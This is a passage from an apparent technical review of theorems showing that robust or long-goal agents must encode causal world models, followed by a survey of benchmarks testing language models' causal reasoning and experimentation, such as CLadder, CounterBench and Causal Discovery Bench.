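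The changes are local interventions, which alter a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value, such as fixing it, shifting it by a constant or reversing it. Anyone can define such a rule without knowing the causal graph. A rule that depends on another variable, such as "make the machine vibrate whenever it is hot", makes no sense if vibration causes heat, because it would create a loop. Richens and Everitt also allow mixtures, in which one of several interventions occurs at random.

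The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose someone offers the agent a bet on the factory machine, which it cannot see. If it accepts, it wins $3 if the machine is hot and loses $2 if it is not. The agent knows that, with probability q, an engineer has shaken the machine. Otherwise the engineer has cooled it, so that it is certainly not hot. Let p stand for P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)), the chance that the machine is hot when somebody shakes it. The overall chance of a hot machine is then q × p, and accepting the bet is worth, on average,

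3qp − 2(1 − qp) = 5qp − 2

A perfect agent accepts when this is above zero, which means q is greater than 0.4/p. If vibration causes heat, p is 0.8 and the agent starts accepting at q = 0.5. If heat causes vibration, p is 0.5 and it starts accepting at q = 0.8. An analyst who knows the stakes can therefore offer the bet at many values of q, note where the agent starts accepting, and calculate p without seeing the machine. The table of observations does not determine p, so an agent that reliably switches at the right point has information that is not in the table.

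Doing the same for a machine that the engineer keeps from vibrating gives the chance of heat without vibration. If the two chances differ, vibration affects heat. With more variables, the analyst considers interventions that fix all but one. The fixed variables that make a difference to the free one are its direct causes. The proof starts with the variables that directly affect the payoff and works backwards. The intuition, according to the Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, is that an agent that can control an outcome despite disturbances must take account of what influences the outcome, then of what influences those influences, and so on.

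Real agents make mistakes, which makes the switching point less certain. If the agent's regret can be as high as 10 cents a bet, it might switch anywhere between q = 0.475 and q = 0.525 if vibration causes heat, and anywhere between 0.76 and 0.84 if heat causes vibration. These ranges don't overlap, so the analyst can still tell the two hypotheses apart. If regret can reach about 46 cents, the ranges meet and a single switching point may fit both. Richens and Everitt prove that, for small regret, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the regret, and that weak causal links may be impossible to recover.

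The theorem is also limited to variables that affect the payoff, directly or through other variables. The bet's payoff depends only on heat, so if heat causes vibration, we can learn from the agent's choices that shaking the machine does not warm it, but not how strongly heat affects vibration. Another exception is rare, finely balanced tasks in which a variable can affect how much the payoff varies but not its average. The agent's best choice then never depends on that variable, so we can learn nothing about the variable from the agent's choices.

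Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions after these changes. Learning to cope with every local intervention therefore requires the same information as learning the causal model. They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI would need the same knowledge.

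The equivalence connects the two groups of theorems. Suppose a developer trains a system only on readings of a machine's vibration and heat, and wants it to predict well after any intervention on either. No training method can guarantee this, because the readings fit both the possibility that heat causes vibration and the possibility that vibration causes heat, and the two require different predictions. Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem hidden inside the learning problem. Even limited data from the changed environment can help. If engineers heat the machine and the developer sees only how often it vibrates afterwards, a rise from 50% to 80% would indicate that heat causes vibration.

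### What the theorem assumes

Richens and Everitt's theorem requires the agent to cope with local interventions on every relevant variable, including variables it cannot observe, and with every mixture of those interventions. This is a very demanding standard. They expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would still have learned some of the causal structure, but the theorem doesn't establish which parts.

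They also assume that the agent's decision does not affect the environment. Betting on a machine's temperature satisfies this assumption, as do most prediction tasks, but driving a car or treating a patient does not. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes this assumption. Its result covers cases such as an industrial robot that moves around and transforms the products it handles.

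Finally, the agent is told which change has occurred. An agent that copes without this information could ignore it if given it, so any knowledge an agent needs when it is told about the change, it also needs when it isn't told. An agent that isn't told must also find out what changed.

### Agents that pursue long goals

The idea that good control requires a model is much older than these theorems. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem in 1970. They proved something weaker than its usual summary, which is that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that a regulator taking the same action in every state can satisfy the theorem, though it is not a model in any useful sense.

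Richens and colleagues proved a result closer to the slogan, about an agent that stays in one environment but has to achieve many different goals there. The environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. A goal's depth is the number of stages it has. The agent is competent if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. The world model is a table giving the probability P of each next state after each action in each state.

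The proof again works by offering choices. Suppose an analyst wants to know the probability that a robot's push will open a stiff door. The robot can meet its goal either by pressing a left-hand button and then opening the door at most k times in 100 pushes, or by pressing a right-hand button and then opening it more than k times. The button it presses shows which result it treats as more likely. If the true probability is 0.7, a perfect agent switches from the right button to the left when k reaches about 70. The analyst can therefore estimate the probability by varying k and finding where the agent switches.

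For an imperfect agent, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals of depth 101 and 0.02 for goals of depth 1,001. Even with δ = 0.9, where the agent may achieve only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the error at depth 1,001 is at most about 0.065. Long goals require so many correct steps that even modest success at them depends on accurate information.

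Richens and colleagues proved, however, that no procedure could recover even rough probabilities from the choices of a perfect agent that only has to bring about the right next state. Their approach therefore gives no grounds for inferring a world model from competence at short tasks.

The world model is also less than a full causal model, because it predicts the results of the agent's own actions but may not specify how variables in the same state affect each other. A factory robot could know exactly how each of its actions changes the combination of vibration and heat without knowing whether vibration causes heat. That would matter if an engineer changed the vibration directly. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

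The researchers also tested agents that break their assumptions. In a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents could handle longer goals.

### Average success, hidden states and memory

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) explains part of that experimental result. It shows that good average performance over a suitable set of goals is enough, even if the agent chooses its actions partly at random. The argument starts from a single bet. If an event has an 80% chance of happening, an agent that always bets on it wins 80% of the time. An agent that bets the wrong way with probability w wins 0.8 − 0.6w of the time, which is a loss of 0.75w as a share of the best possible win rate. If its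 loss on such bets averages 3%, it can be betting the wrong way only 4% of the time. Bets close to 50–50 reveal much less, because betting the wrong way barely lowers the agent's win rate.

Nayebi also shows that such an agent must have reached the intervention rung of Pearl's ladder, provided that choosing an action amounts to intervening. Its choices then reveal the results of interventions, but they don't in general reveal counterfactuals, even if the agent is perfect. The agent may know that each of two actions succeeds half the time without knowing whether the second would have succeeded on an occasion when the first one failed. No trial could fill the same gap for the severely ill patient who died after treatment. The gap disappears when each action has only one possible result in each state.

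Real agents rarely see everything that matters. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem about long goals to environments whose states are partly hidden. The extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the hidden states and the agent can achieve a goal without noticing. The best plan requires knowledge only for the first move, after which the agent wanders at random until the required events have happened, with no penalty for taking a long time. Cifuentes notes that the result fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes, and that it might also fail if time mattered. Since people judge most real tasks by what they can observe and how long the tasks take, this extension is less useful in practice than it sounds.

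An agent that cannot see which situation it is in has to remember clues. *What Capable Agents Must Know* includes a theorem about which differences it must remember. If two histories end with the same observation but call for opposite bets, both with high confidence, an agent can do well on both only if its memory distinguishes them. The agent can forget differences that no task tests without performing any worse.

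*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for agents that are not told about a change in their environment. The paper's example is a simulated corridor that ends in a fork. The agent knew whether its goal was up or down, but in one version of the world the up and down controls were reversed. An agent without memory reached the goal 19% of the time, which is worse than guessing, because contradictory training often left it dithering at the fork. Agents with memory succeeded 75% to 88% of the time. A memoryless agent given a label for the version it was in always succeeded.

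The corridor contained no clues about which version the agent was in. When the agent first reached the fork, Yamin and colleagues could not tell from its internal state how the controls worked. After an agent with memory had tried one branch and come back, they could tell with at least 97% accuracy. The agent had in effect run a small experiment and remembered the result. This is similar to the strategy that Lampinen and colleagues taught by imitation.

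### Agents that are good at only some things

The theorems so far assume that an agent is competent across a whole family of tasks, but real agents are good at some tasks and bad at others. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that this unevenness is unavoidable. They study agents that choose actions without randomness, based only on the current state and goal. They prove that if such an agent is imperfect, it will fall below any given minimum standard on some sufficiently long goal, so no performance guarantee for it can cover goals of every length.

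Lu and colleagues check one transition at a time, meaning a step from one state to another after a given action. They use goals whose best achievable success rate depends only on that transition's probability. If the agent passes, they can estimate the probability from its choices, with a small error that shrinks as the goals get longer and the agent's failure rate falls. They tried this in a simulated maze with 625 cells. The agent consistently fetched a key and opened a door when they put these at transitions that had passed, but it often got stuck in loops when they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed.

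To certify a transition with this check, the tester must already know its true probability or have a good estimate from a simulator or records. The check can therefore audit what an agent knows, but it is a poor way to learn about a world the tester doesn't understand. Lu and colleagues prove that, for goals at which the agent does badly, one can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour would count as competent. Someone who saw only the behaviour therefore could not tell whether the agent was bad in this world or good in a different one.

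### From the theorems to a deployed system

These theorems establish what follows if an agent succeeds widely enough. They don't show that a particular chatbot, robot or medical model contains a causal model, because only testing can establish whether it succeeds that widely. High accuracy on data like the training data is not enough. The network that told stars from moons by their position had that accuracy, but it failed when the positions changed.

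Testing can only partly establish the premise of the theorem about robust agents, because the theorem covers an infinite number of mixtures of interventions and a tester can try only some of them. The tester also chooses which variables to change, and may overlook the one that matters. If a factory system copes with changes in vibration but nobody has tested it with a worn bearing, its success is not evidence that it has learned what the bearing does. It is easier to justify the limited conclusion that the system has the causal information needed for the kinds of change it handled.

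Even complete success would not show how the system works. The theorems show that someone could calculate a causal model from the agent's choices. An enormous table listing the right choice for every possible change would also succeed, because it contains the same information as the causal model. People who think understanding requires an internal model as well as the right behaviour would not accept that the table understands cause and effect. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that an agent uses its world model to plan.

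Doing badly on a test also does not prove that an agent lacks causal information. The agent may have learned how its environment works but still make poor decisions because it plans badly.

The theorems support firmer conclusions about what can be learned from training data. A company might say that its system learned only from records of past events and will stay reliable when people act on its predictions. Unless those records came from experiments, or the company can defend some assumption about how the data arose, they fit several causal explanations that predict different results. The company should then be able to say what rules out all but the explanation it relies on.

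## Written tests of causal reasoning in language models

The theorems about robust agents apply only to systems that succeed widely enough. The easiest way to check whether a language model does is to give it written questions with known answers. Researchers using this method have reached very different conclusions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 95% on one test of causal reasoning but 50%, the score expected from guessing, on another that looks very similar.

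### From naming causes to calculating effects

In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues gave language models the names of two variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which one affects the other. GPT-4 did better than statistical methods that used measurements of the variables. But a model that has read about the weather can answer from the names alone, so this test mainly measures causal knowledge.

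Corr2Cause, a test that Zhijing Jin and colleagues released the same year, labels its variables with letters instead of names. Each question states which of a few variables correlate, and the model has to decide whether a causal claim follows. For example, suppose A and B each correlate with C but not with each other, and no other variables are involved. If C caused either A or B, then A and B would normally correlate too, so both must be causes of C. The language models of the time did little better than guessing.

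CLadder, which Jin also led, has questions on all three rungs of Pearl's ladder. A program picks a causal graph and a set of probabilities, computes the answer, and turns the result into a yes-or-no question, usually with an everyday story. In the original tests GPT-4 scored 62%, according to Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, who also reprint some of the questions. One concerns patients whom doctors assign to a drug treatment, only some of whom take the drugs:

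| | Have freckles | Take all assigned drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Not assigned the treatment | 30% | 18% |
| Assigned the treatment | 29% | 59% |

Will taking all the assigned drugs increase the chance of freckles? In the causal graph, assignment affects drug-taking, drug-taking affects freckles, and something unobserved affects both drug-taking and freckles. Because of this confounder, we can't simply compare patients who take the drugs with patients who don't. But assignment is what statisticians call an instrument: it changes drug-taking, it has nothing to do with the confounder, and it can affect freckles only through drug-taking. Assignment raises drug-taking by 41 percentage points and lowers freckles by 1 point, so the effect of taking the drugs is

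(0.29 − 0.30) / (0.59 − 0.18) = −0.01 / 0.41 ≈ −0.024

Taking the drugs lowers the chance of freckles by about 2.4 percentage points, so the answer is "no". This calculation assumes that the drugs affect everyone equally. Without that assumption, the same figures would also fit an average rise, because the drugs might act differently on people who never take them.

A model could reach the right answer without doing any of this. It might rely on the fact that drugs rarely cause freckles, or it might compare the first two percentages in the question, 30% and 29%, and answer "no" because the second is smaller.

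### Shortcuts in CLadder

More than 20 later evaluations of language models used CLadder data, and some researchers cited the results as evidence that the models can reason about causes. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (October 2026), Clarke, Karn and colleagues examined what a high score on CLadder shows. They used CLadder's program to generate 9,866 new questions and put them to several generations of models. GPT-3.5 scored 56%, while GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 92% and 95% when set to generate intermediate reasoning steps before answering.

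Clarke and colleagues found that the program leaves patterns in its questions. In many questions about the average effect of one variable on another, comparing the first two probabilities almost always gives the right answer, even if the question contains five more. Another pattern occurs in questions about collider bias, an association that appears between two independent causes when we look only at cases that share their effect. For example, if a college admits students who are good at either sport or mathematics, its good athletes will tend to be worse at mathematics, although neither ability affects the other. Because the causes are independent, someone who notices the pattern can answer CLadder's collider questions from the wording alone. The correct answer is always "no" when the question asks whether one cause affects the other, and always "yes" when it asks whether one cause does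 not affect the other.

To see how well such patterns predict the answers, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple program that takes a vote among many decision trees. They gave it surface features of each question, such as its length, its first, second and last probabilities, and whether it contained words like "increase" or "or". They did not give it the causal graph. The random forest averaged 87% on questions it had not seen in training.

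They then deleted parts of the questions. Removing the background conditions, the causal graph or both lowered the scores of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Removing one or all of the probabilities lowered scores more, but the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Some answers also depended on words that should not matter. In one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" changed GPT-5.2's answers from almost always right to almost always wrong.

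Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models are most likely using patterns learned from CLadder data during training. This would be a form of test contamination, in which a test or something very like it gets into a model's training data. Contamination is plausible because many public repositories contain copies of CLadder, but nobody outside the companies can check what their models were trained on. GPT-5.5 scored about the same on the new questions as on the published ones, which suggests that it had not memorised individual answers. It could still have learned patterns in how the program generated the questions. Four smaller models scored 52% to 64% before training on 16,000 CLadder questions, and all scored above 94% afterwards.

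### Do the models depend on those shortcuts?

A high score on CLadder is weak evidence of causal reasoning if a program that never sees the causal graph can reach 87%. It is harder to show that the language models get their scores the same way. The table compares the random forest with the three models that used reasoning, on two kinds of question and the whole test.

| | Random forest | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
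|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collider bias | 100% | 58.6% | 94.5% | 69.7% |
| Deterministic counterfactuals | 48.6% | 88.9% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| All questions | 86.8% | 91.7% | 94.7% | 93.5% |

The collider questions have the easiest pattern in the test, yet two of the three models evidently had not learned it. On deterministic counterfactual questions, where fixed rules leave nothing to chance, Clarke and colleagues' random forest could only guess, while the language models did well. Overall, the random forest got 13.2% of questions wrong and GPT-5.5 got 5.3% wrong. GPT-5.5 must therefore have correctly answered at least about 60% of the questions the random forest missed, even if all of its own errors were among them. The patterns the random forest used cannot account for GPT-5.5's score, though it may have learned subtler ones.

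The deletion results are ambiguous too. Clarke and colleagues expected accuracy to fall to 50% when they removed a number that the calculation needs. But suppose the answer depends on which of two probabilities is larger, and each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Someone who knows only that the first is 80% should bet that the second is smaller, and will be right 80% of the time. Averaged over all possible values of the first, this strategy is right 75% of the time, so an excellent reasoner would still score 25 points above chance. Removing every number removes this clue, but some questions can still be answered from the graph. If A and B are independent causes of C, changing A will not change B, whatever the probabilities are.

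The description of the graph is not always essential either. The freckles question gives the four percentages needed for an instrumental variable calculation, and the words "assigned" and "taking" suggest which variable is the instrument, so a good statistician could probably reconstruct the graph.

Even proof that a model used a shortcut would not show that it was unable to reason. A student who can solve equations may still pick an exam answer because it is the only positive option. Testing whether a model can do the calculation requires questions for which the shortcut gives a different answer. Another CLadder question that Yu and Zhou reprint meets this requirement. It asks whether having a sister increases the chance of low cholesterol. Patients assigned a treatment are more likely to have low cholesterol than those not assigned it (76% against 71%) and less likely to have a sister (8%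 against 48%). Comparing the first two numbers suggests that the answer is "yes". The calculation gives (0.76 − 0.71) / (0.08 − 0.48) = −0.125, a fall of 12.5 percentage points, so the answer is "no". A model's score on only these questions would be much more informative than its average on the whole test.

### The puzzle of CounterBench

Clarke and colleagues also argue that success on CLadder does not carry over to a similar test, *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025). It has 1,200 yes-or-no questions about invented events, and the correct answer to half of the questions is "yes". In one example, slightly shortened, an event called Nuv causes another called Druk. The absence of Druk leads to Plog, which leads to Skrim. Either Skrim or Druk leads to Zimb, which leads to Yurd, which leads to Wrox. The model has to say whether Wrox would still happen if Nuv did not. The answer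 is "yes", because without Nuv there is no Druk, so Plog occurs, followed by Skrim, Zimb, Yurd and Wrox.

Every GPT model that Clarke and colleagues tested on CounterBench scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, while the random forest scored 79.1%. They asked the models for one-word answers and let only GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol reason before answering. Those two did no better, at 50.3% and 52.1%, so the one-word format cannot fully explain the low scores.

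These scores look odd next to the original results. When Chen and colleagues asked the questions plainly, most models scored near 50%, some by giving the same answer to almost every question. With detailed step-by-step instructions, GPT-4o rose from 52.8% to 89.4% and DeepSeek-V3 from 51.9% to 91.8%. Both models are much older than GPT-5.5, and it would be surprising if GPT-5.5 lacked an ability they had.

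Those instructions may have helped in two ways, by making a model work step by step and by having it treat each causal link as a combination of AND, OR and NOT. The questions rule out unmentioned causes but don't specify whether a cause always produces its effect, so a model that interprets "causes" more loosely might reason sensibly and still give answers that don't match the answer key.

There are some reasons to be careful with the answer key. Two doctoral students agreed with it on 97.75% of a sample of 200 questions, but only after receiving practice examples and detailed guidelines. In one worked example in the step-by-step prompt, pexu causes kraz, hwax requires pexu without kraz, and somebody has observed hwax. This is impossible as written, because hwax can never occur if pexu always causes kraz. The test questions may not share this flaw. Clarke and colleagues label their results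 "CounterBench Alpha", so they may have used a different version of the test.

The random forest's score probably comes from a pattern in the wording of the questions, since the model was at chance on CLadder's own deterministic counterfactuals. If every link in a chain is an ordinary cause, removing the first event removes the last one, and the answer is "no". A "yes" usually requires an "or" or an extra "not" in the question, and the presence of "or" is one of the features the random forest uses.

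GPT-5.5's result is harder to explain, because it scored 94% on those same counterfactuals. It may have used a pattern in CLadder that the random forest missed, or its 50% on CounterBench may come from a different reading of "causes", from the answer key or from the way the test was run. Reading the model's intermediate steps on the questions it got wrong could show which explanation is right. Until someone does that, the 50% is poor evidence that GPT-5.5 cannot work out a counterfactual.

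### Familiar words and invented ones

A model trained on a lot of text about smoking may answer a question about smoking without using the numbers in the question. To test for this, Yu and Zhou replaced the names of variables with symbols, such as X₁ for "smoking" and X₂ for "cancer". A model that reasons from the graph and the numbers should do equally well with the symbols. On CLadder's questions about interventions, the average score of nine large open models fell from 64.2% to 57.5%. In a group of five smaller models, scores fell by about 21 points on stories about vaccines, where people have strong beliefs about what causes what, but didn't fall on stories about water.

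The replacement sometimes made a question inconsistent. In the freckles question as Yu and Zhou print it, freckles are X₃ in the percentages but X₂ in the question itself. Another question became whether "X₂ coffee" makes an alarm more likely to ring, although its figures still refer to people who "drink coffee". Errors like these may explain some of the lost accuracy.

Yu and Zhou found larger drops, of 30 and 18 points, on CRASS and e-CARE, two tests of everyday causal judgement, when they replaced every noun with a placeholder such as X₁. Everyday judgements depend on what the nouns mean. Nobody can say what happens when an X₁ lands on an X₂ without knowing whether X₁ is a feather or a brick. These results confirm that the models use their knowledge of the world, which is what such tests are meant to measure.

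Most of the models in *Caliper* also had to answer immediately. DeepSeek-R1, which generates reasoning first, lost only 3.2 points on CLadder, though about a fifth of its outputs contained no usable answer.

In *CausalityCheck*, Li, Duo and colleagues (2026) found the opposite effect: invented words raised scores. They took questions about passages describing individual events and replaced one name in each with a made-up word throughout. Across four tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 69.7% on the original wording and 80.9% with the made-up words. This is probably because the passages still contained everything needed to answer, while the invented names made the model less likely to answer from memory. Familiar content raises or lowers a model's score depending on whether what the model remembers agrees with the correct answer.

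On the same test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much more reliable at identifying a cause than at checking an explanation of how that cause worked. It answered 99.8% of the original causal questions correctly but scored 59.5% when judging whether a given chain of causes was valid. Guessing would score about 50% on that task.

Researchers can also limit the use of memory by choosing causal links that a model could not guess. For *METER*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected pairs of events and discarded any that recent models could connect without reading the accompanying passage. They then asked three questions about each of 4,145 passages, with five options per question: what caused an event, what a new action would lead to, and what would have happened if something in the past had been different. Gemini 3 Pro scored 93.5%, 81.9% and 73.1% on these questions, while people scored 95.8%, 92.8%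 and 91.0%.

The first kind of question is close to reading comprehension, because the passage often states the cause. An AI model wrote the answers to the other two kinds and people checked them, so some might be wrong. But human scores fell by less than 5 points between the first kind and the third, so errors in the answer key cannot explain most of Gemini's 20-point fall. When the smaller Gemini 3 Flash failed to identify a cause, it most often chose a true but irrelevant detail from the passage, whereas half of its wrong answers to the counterfactual questions were statements with no basis in the passage.

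### Open questions and research tasks

*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces WhatIfBench, a set of 220 open questions such as "What if smartphones had never been widely adopted?", which the model answers with an essay. Half of the score is the share of the essay's causal links that its text properly supports. The other half depends on how well the essay covers a list of points written for that question. GPT-5.5 scored highest of six models, with 64.6%. The most common fault in weak answers was stating a consequence without explaining how it would come about.

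GPT-5.4 marked the essays, and its marks correlated fairly closely with human marks (0.83, compared with 0.94 between two people). Nobody knows what a world without smartphones would have been like, so the marks measure how coherent an explanation is. A coherent essay could still be wrong, so GPT-5.5's score of 64.6% does not mean that about a third of its predictions were false.

To measure a policy's effect, a researcher has to design a study before calculating anything. *InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave models the background to 744 published social science studies and asked the models to propose a method, variables, assumptions and checks. To estimate how a tax cut affected regional economies, for example, a researcher might compare changes in output between regions with and without the cut. That comparison works only if output in the two groups would have followed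 parallel trends without the cut, and a good design has to state and test this assumption.

GPT-5.1 had the highest overall score of the models that Shi and colleagues tested, at 0.578, and chose the same statistical model as the published study 49.3% of the time. Researchers can often study the same policy in several defensible ways, so this marking may penalise a good design that differs from the original. Still, the models often failed to arrive at the design that experts had used.

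*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tests whether models can carry out the causal analysis itself. Each task gives the model a story about an invented causal system, usually with a table of data, and lets it write and run code. Some variables are hidden or badly measured. For some questions, the correct response is that the question cannot be answered from the data.

On an exam of 100 tasks, GPT-6 Astra passed 96.1% of the 34 that had a simple right or wrong answer, averaged over three runs. Another 39 tasks called for numerical answers, which Leban and colleagues graded by the size of the error. On a harder exam of 200 tasks, GPT-6 Astra passed 90.4% of the 97 right-or-wrong tasks but came fourth of 12 models overall, largely because it understated how uncertain its estimates were. All the models did this. The ranges they gave should have contained the true effect 95% of the time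 but did so less often, mostly because the ranges were too narrow rather than because the estimates were far off.

Every model could reconstruct the causal graph from the story almost perfectly. Deciding whether the graph and the data were enough to determine an effect was harder. Even models that correctly answered nearly all the answerable questions declined to answer only about half of the unanswerable ones. Their most common reasoning error was to claim that an effect could be determined when it could not, usually because the system contained an instrument.

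### Why the verdicts differ

CausalDS and CLadder have conflicting rules about instruments. CausalDS counts an effect as answerable only if the causal graph and the data determine it without further assumptions. Under that rule, a model should decline to answer the freckles question, because the calculation also assumes that the drugs affect everyone equally. CLadder's answer key gives "no" as the correct answer, so a model that applied either test's rule perfectly would lose marks on the other.

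Answer format affects scores more than many headlines suggest. On the same CLadder questions, GPT-5.2 scored 76% without reasoning and 92% with it. When researchers ask for a single word, they measure what a model can do without working anything out. This may be a fair test of a chatbot that answers instantly, but it is weak evidence of what a model can do when it has time to reason. Yu and Zhou therefore limit their conclusion to models that answer directly, without examples or extra training.

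Tools matter for a similar reason. A model that has to estimate an effect from a table with thousands of rows can do it easily by running code, but without code it might fail even if it chose the right formula. With tools, failures are more likely to reflect the choice of method. In CausalDS, faulty tool use was the least common reason for failure.

Percentages from different tests are also not comparable. Guessing gives 50% on CLadder and 20% on METER, while an essay has no guessing score. The tests also cover different models. Of the 2026 tests described here, only CausalDS included a GPT-6 model, and several of the least favorable results come from systems that companies have since replaced. GPT-5.5 passed 81.0% of the right-or-wrong tasks on the exam where GPT-6 Astra passed 96.1%.

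### What written tests can establish

Of these tests, CausalDS provides the best evidence against the conjecture that language models only recite causal facts, because it generates new graphs, stories and data. It also replaced the stories and variable names without changing the underlying systems, and the results stayed stable. GPT-6 Astra's results on CausalDS are hard to explain as recitation. They show that the model can often draw a correct causal conclusion from a description and data, at least when the description is accurate and complete.

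A poor score is harder to interpret. It may mean that the model cannot reason about causes, that it read the question differently than the author intended, or that it had no space to work out the answer. On CounterBench, for example, an extra page of instructions raised GPT-4o's accuracy from chance to nearly 90%. Before concluding that a model cannot reason about causes, researchers need to try the same questions in other formats and check the answer key against the answers of people who have not been trained on it.

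A model could do well on every test described here and still choose useless experiments. Whoever writes a test has already decided which variables matter, and has either described how they are connected or supplied the data. A doctor facing an unfamiliar disease, or an engineer with a broken machine, has to decide what to measure and what to change.

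## Tests in which the system must run its own experiments

A system that runs its own experiments has to choose what to change, and some choices are uninformative. If an engineer runs the factory machine faster, its vibration and heat will probably both rise, whichever causes the other, and the engineer still won't know whether to buy the damper. Shaking the machine while keeping its running speed constant would show whether vibration causes the heat. A good experimenter has to think of the rival explanations, find an intervention for which they predict different results, and take enough readings to rule out chance. The theorems about robust agents describe what a system must know if it already copes with interventions. These tests show whether it can find that out.

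### Direct and total effects

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) has language models run experiments on invented systems. Each system has an outcome and several other variables, and the model must find which variables affect the outcome directly. A variable's direct effect is the change it produces in the outcome when the experimenter holds every other variable fixed. Its total effect also includes changes that pass through other variables.

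Suppose that A affects B and B affects Y, with no other arrows (A → B → Y). Each unit of A adds 2 to B, and each unit of B adds 3 to Y:

B = 2A + noise

Y = 3B + noise

| Experiment | Average Y when A = 0 | Average Y when A = 1 | Effect of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change A and let B respond | 0 | 6 | 6 (total) |
| Change A and hold B at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (direct) |

An experimenter who changes only A will see Y rise by 6 and may list A as a direct cause. Randomising A doesn't prevent this mistake, because A does affect Y, but only through B. The experimenter has to hold B fixed while changing A to discover this.

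A system can make the opposite mistake and overlook a direct cause. If A also had a direct effect of −6 on Y, its direct and indirect effects would cancel out (2 × 3 − 6 = 0), and changing A alone would leave Y the same.

Whether the total or the direct effect matters depends on what someone plans to do. A doctor choosing a pill to prevent strokes mainly wants to know its total effect. But a pill that works only by lowering blood pressure won't help a patient if another treatment holds their blood pressure constant. To predict that, the doctor needs to know that the pill has no direct effect on strokes.

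### A hidden system and a limited budget

Liu and colleagues labelled the variables with random strings so that the names gave no clues. The model had a fixed budget to spend on records of the system running undisturbed and on experiments, which cost more. In each experiment, it chose which variables to set and what values to give them in two randomly assigned groups. At the end, the model submitted a list of direct causes and the size of each effect.

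Liu and colleagues ran 13 models through 3,802 of these episodes and traced the errors to how the model had handled each variable. They attribute 94.5% of the errors to steps before the final inference. Most often, the model had never tested the variable or tested it without holding the others fixed.

That percentage may be too high. These systems have no hidden variables, so a model can estimate direct effects without an experiment, by comparing undisturbed records in which the other variables have similar values. The scoring counts a variable assessed only this way as "never tested", so it counts a mistake in the comparison as a failure to experiment instead of an error of inference.

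A smaller study by Liu and colleagues provides clearer evidence. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-tier model, ready-made experimental data on 15 systems. It identified exactly the right causes in 14 systems when each experiment had held the other candidate causes fixed, but in only 9 when the experiments had let them respond to the intervention. It could have obtained better data in both cases. The model could interpret a good experiment but often failed to notice when one had measured the wrong effect. Even when the researchers showed it the causal graph and asked only for the sizes of the effects, it ran no controlled experiments in any of 15 attempts.

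A budget 125 times larger raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate from 17% to 78%, but only 15% of its attempts at that budget included a controlled experiment. Liu and colleagues conclude that the larger budget helped because the model could blindly test more candidates. The model may also have been estimating direct effects from the extra records, which is a legitimate method when no variables are hidden. With a few basic statistical tools, it did better on the smallest budget than it had without tools on the largest.

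The default budget was large enough for a competent experimenter to find the right causes. A simple statistical procedure, which tests each variable while holding the others fixed and then applies a standard significance test, found them in 299 of 300 trials. With a fifth of that budget, it succeeded in only 60. The comparison is a little unfair to the language models, because the procedure's designers had already chosen which experiment to run.

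In a test that gave six models the same 15 systems, GPT-6 Astra ran controlled experiments without prompting and found exactly the right causes every time. Gemini 3.8 Flash, from a cheaper tier of models, succeeded on 14. The two weakest models used experiments to settle whether a variable was a cause for only 2% and 5% of the candidates, yet they listed the causes correctly for 2 and 5 of the systems. A correct list is therefore weak evidence that a model collected the data needed to support it.

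Liu and colleagues also gave models a five-step procedure to follow in the prompt. Three models that had never run a controlled experiment then began to run them, and found the right causes in 87%, 73% and 40% of cases. Two other models that ran controlled experiments without being told to found the right causes in only 60% and 53% of cases. A model can control the right variables and still miss the causes if it skips a candidate or takes too few samples.

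The study tested only six models on 15 systems, and most of the detailed comparisons used only Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every simulated relationship was also linear, meaning that each extra unit of A adds the same average amount to Y whatever the values of the other variables. In systems that aren't linear, the value at which an experimenter holds a variable can greatly change the result. For example, someone who tests a fertiliser without watering the plants will conclude that it doesn't work.

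### Interpreting experiments that someone else ran

*ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) gives reason to doubt that language models can interpret experiments well and need help only with designing them, despite what Claude Sonnet 4.6's 14 out of 15 might suggest. The model receives tables of results from interventions it did not choose on a small system of on/off variables. It has to write a rule for each variable that depends on others, such as "Y is on when A is on and B is off". A program then runs the rules under both the interventions in the tables and new ones.

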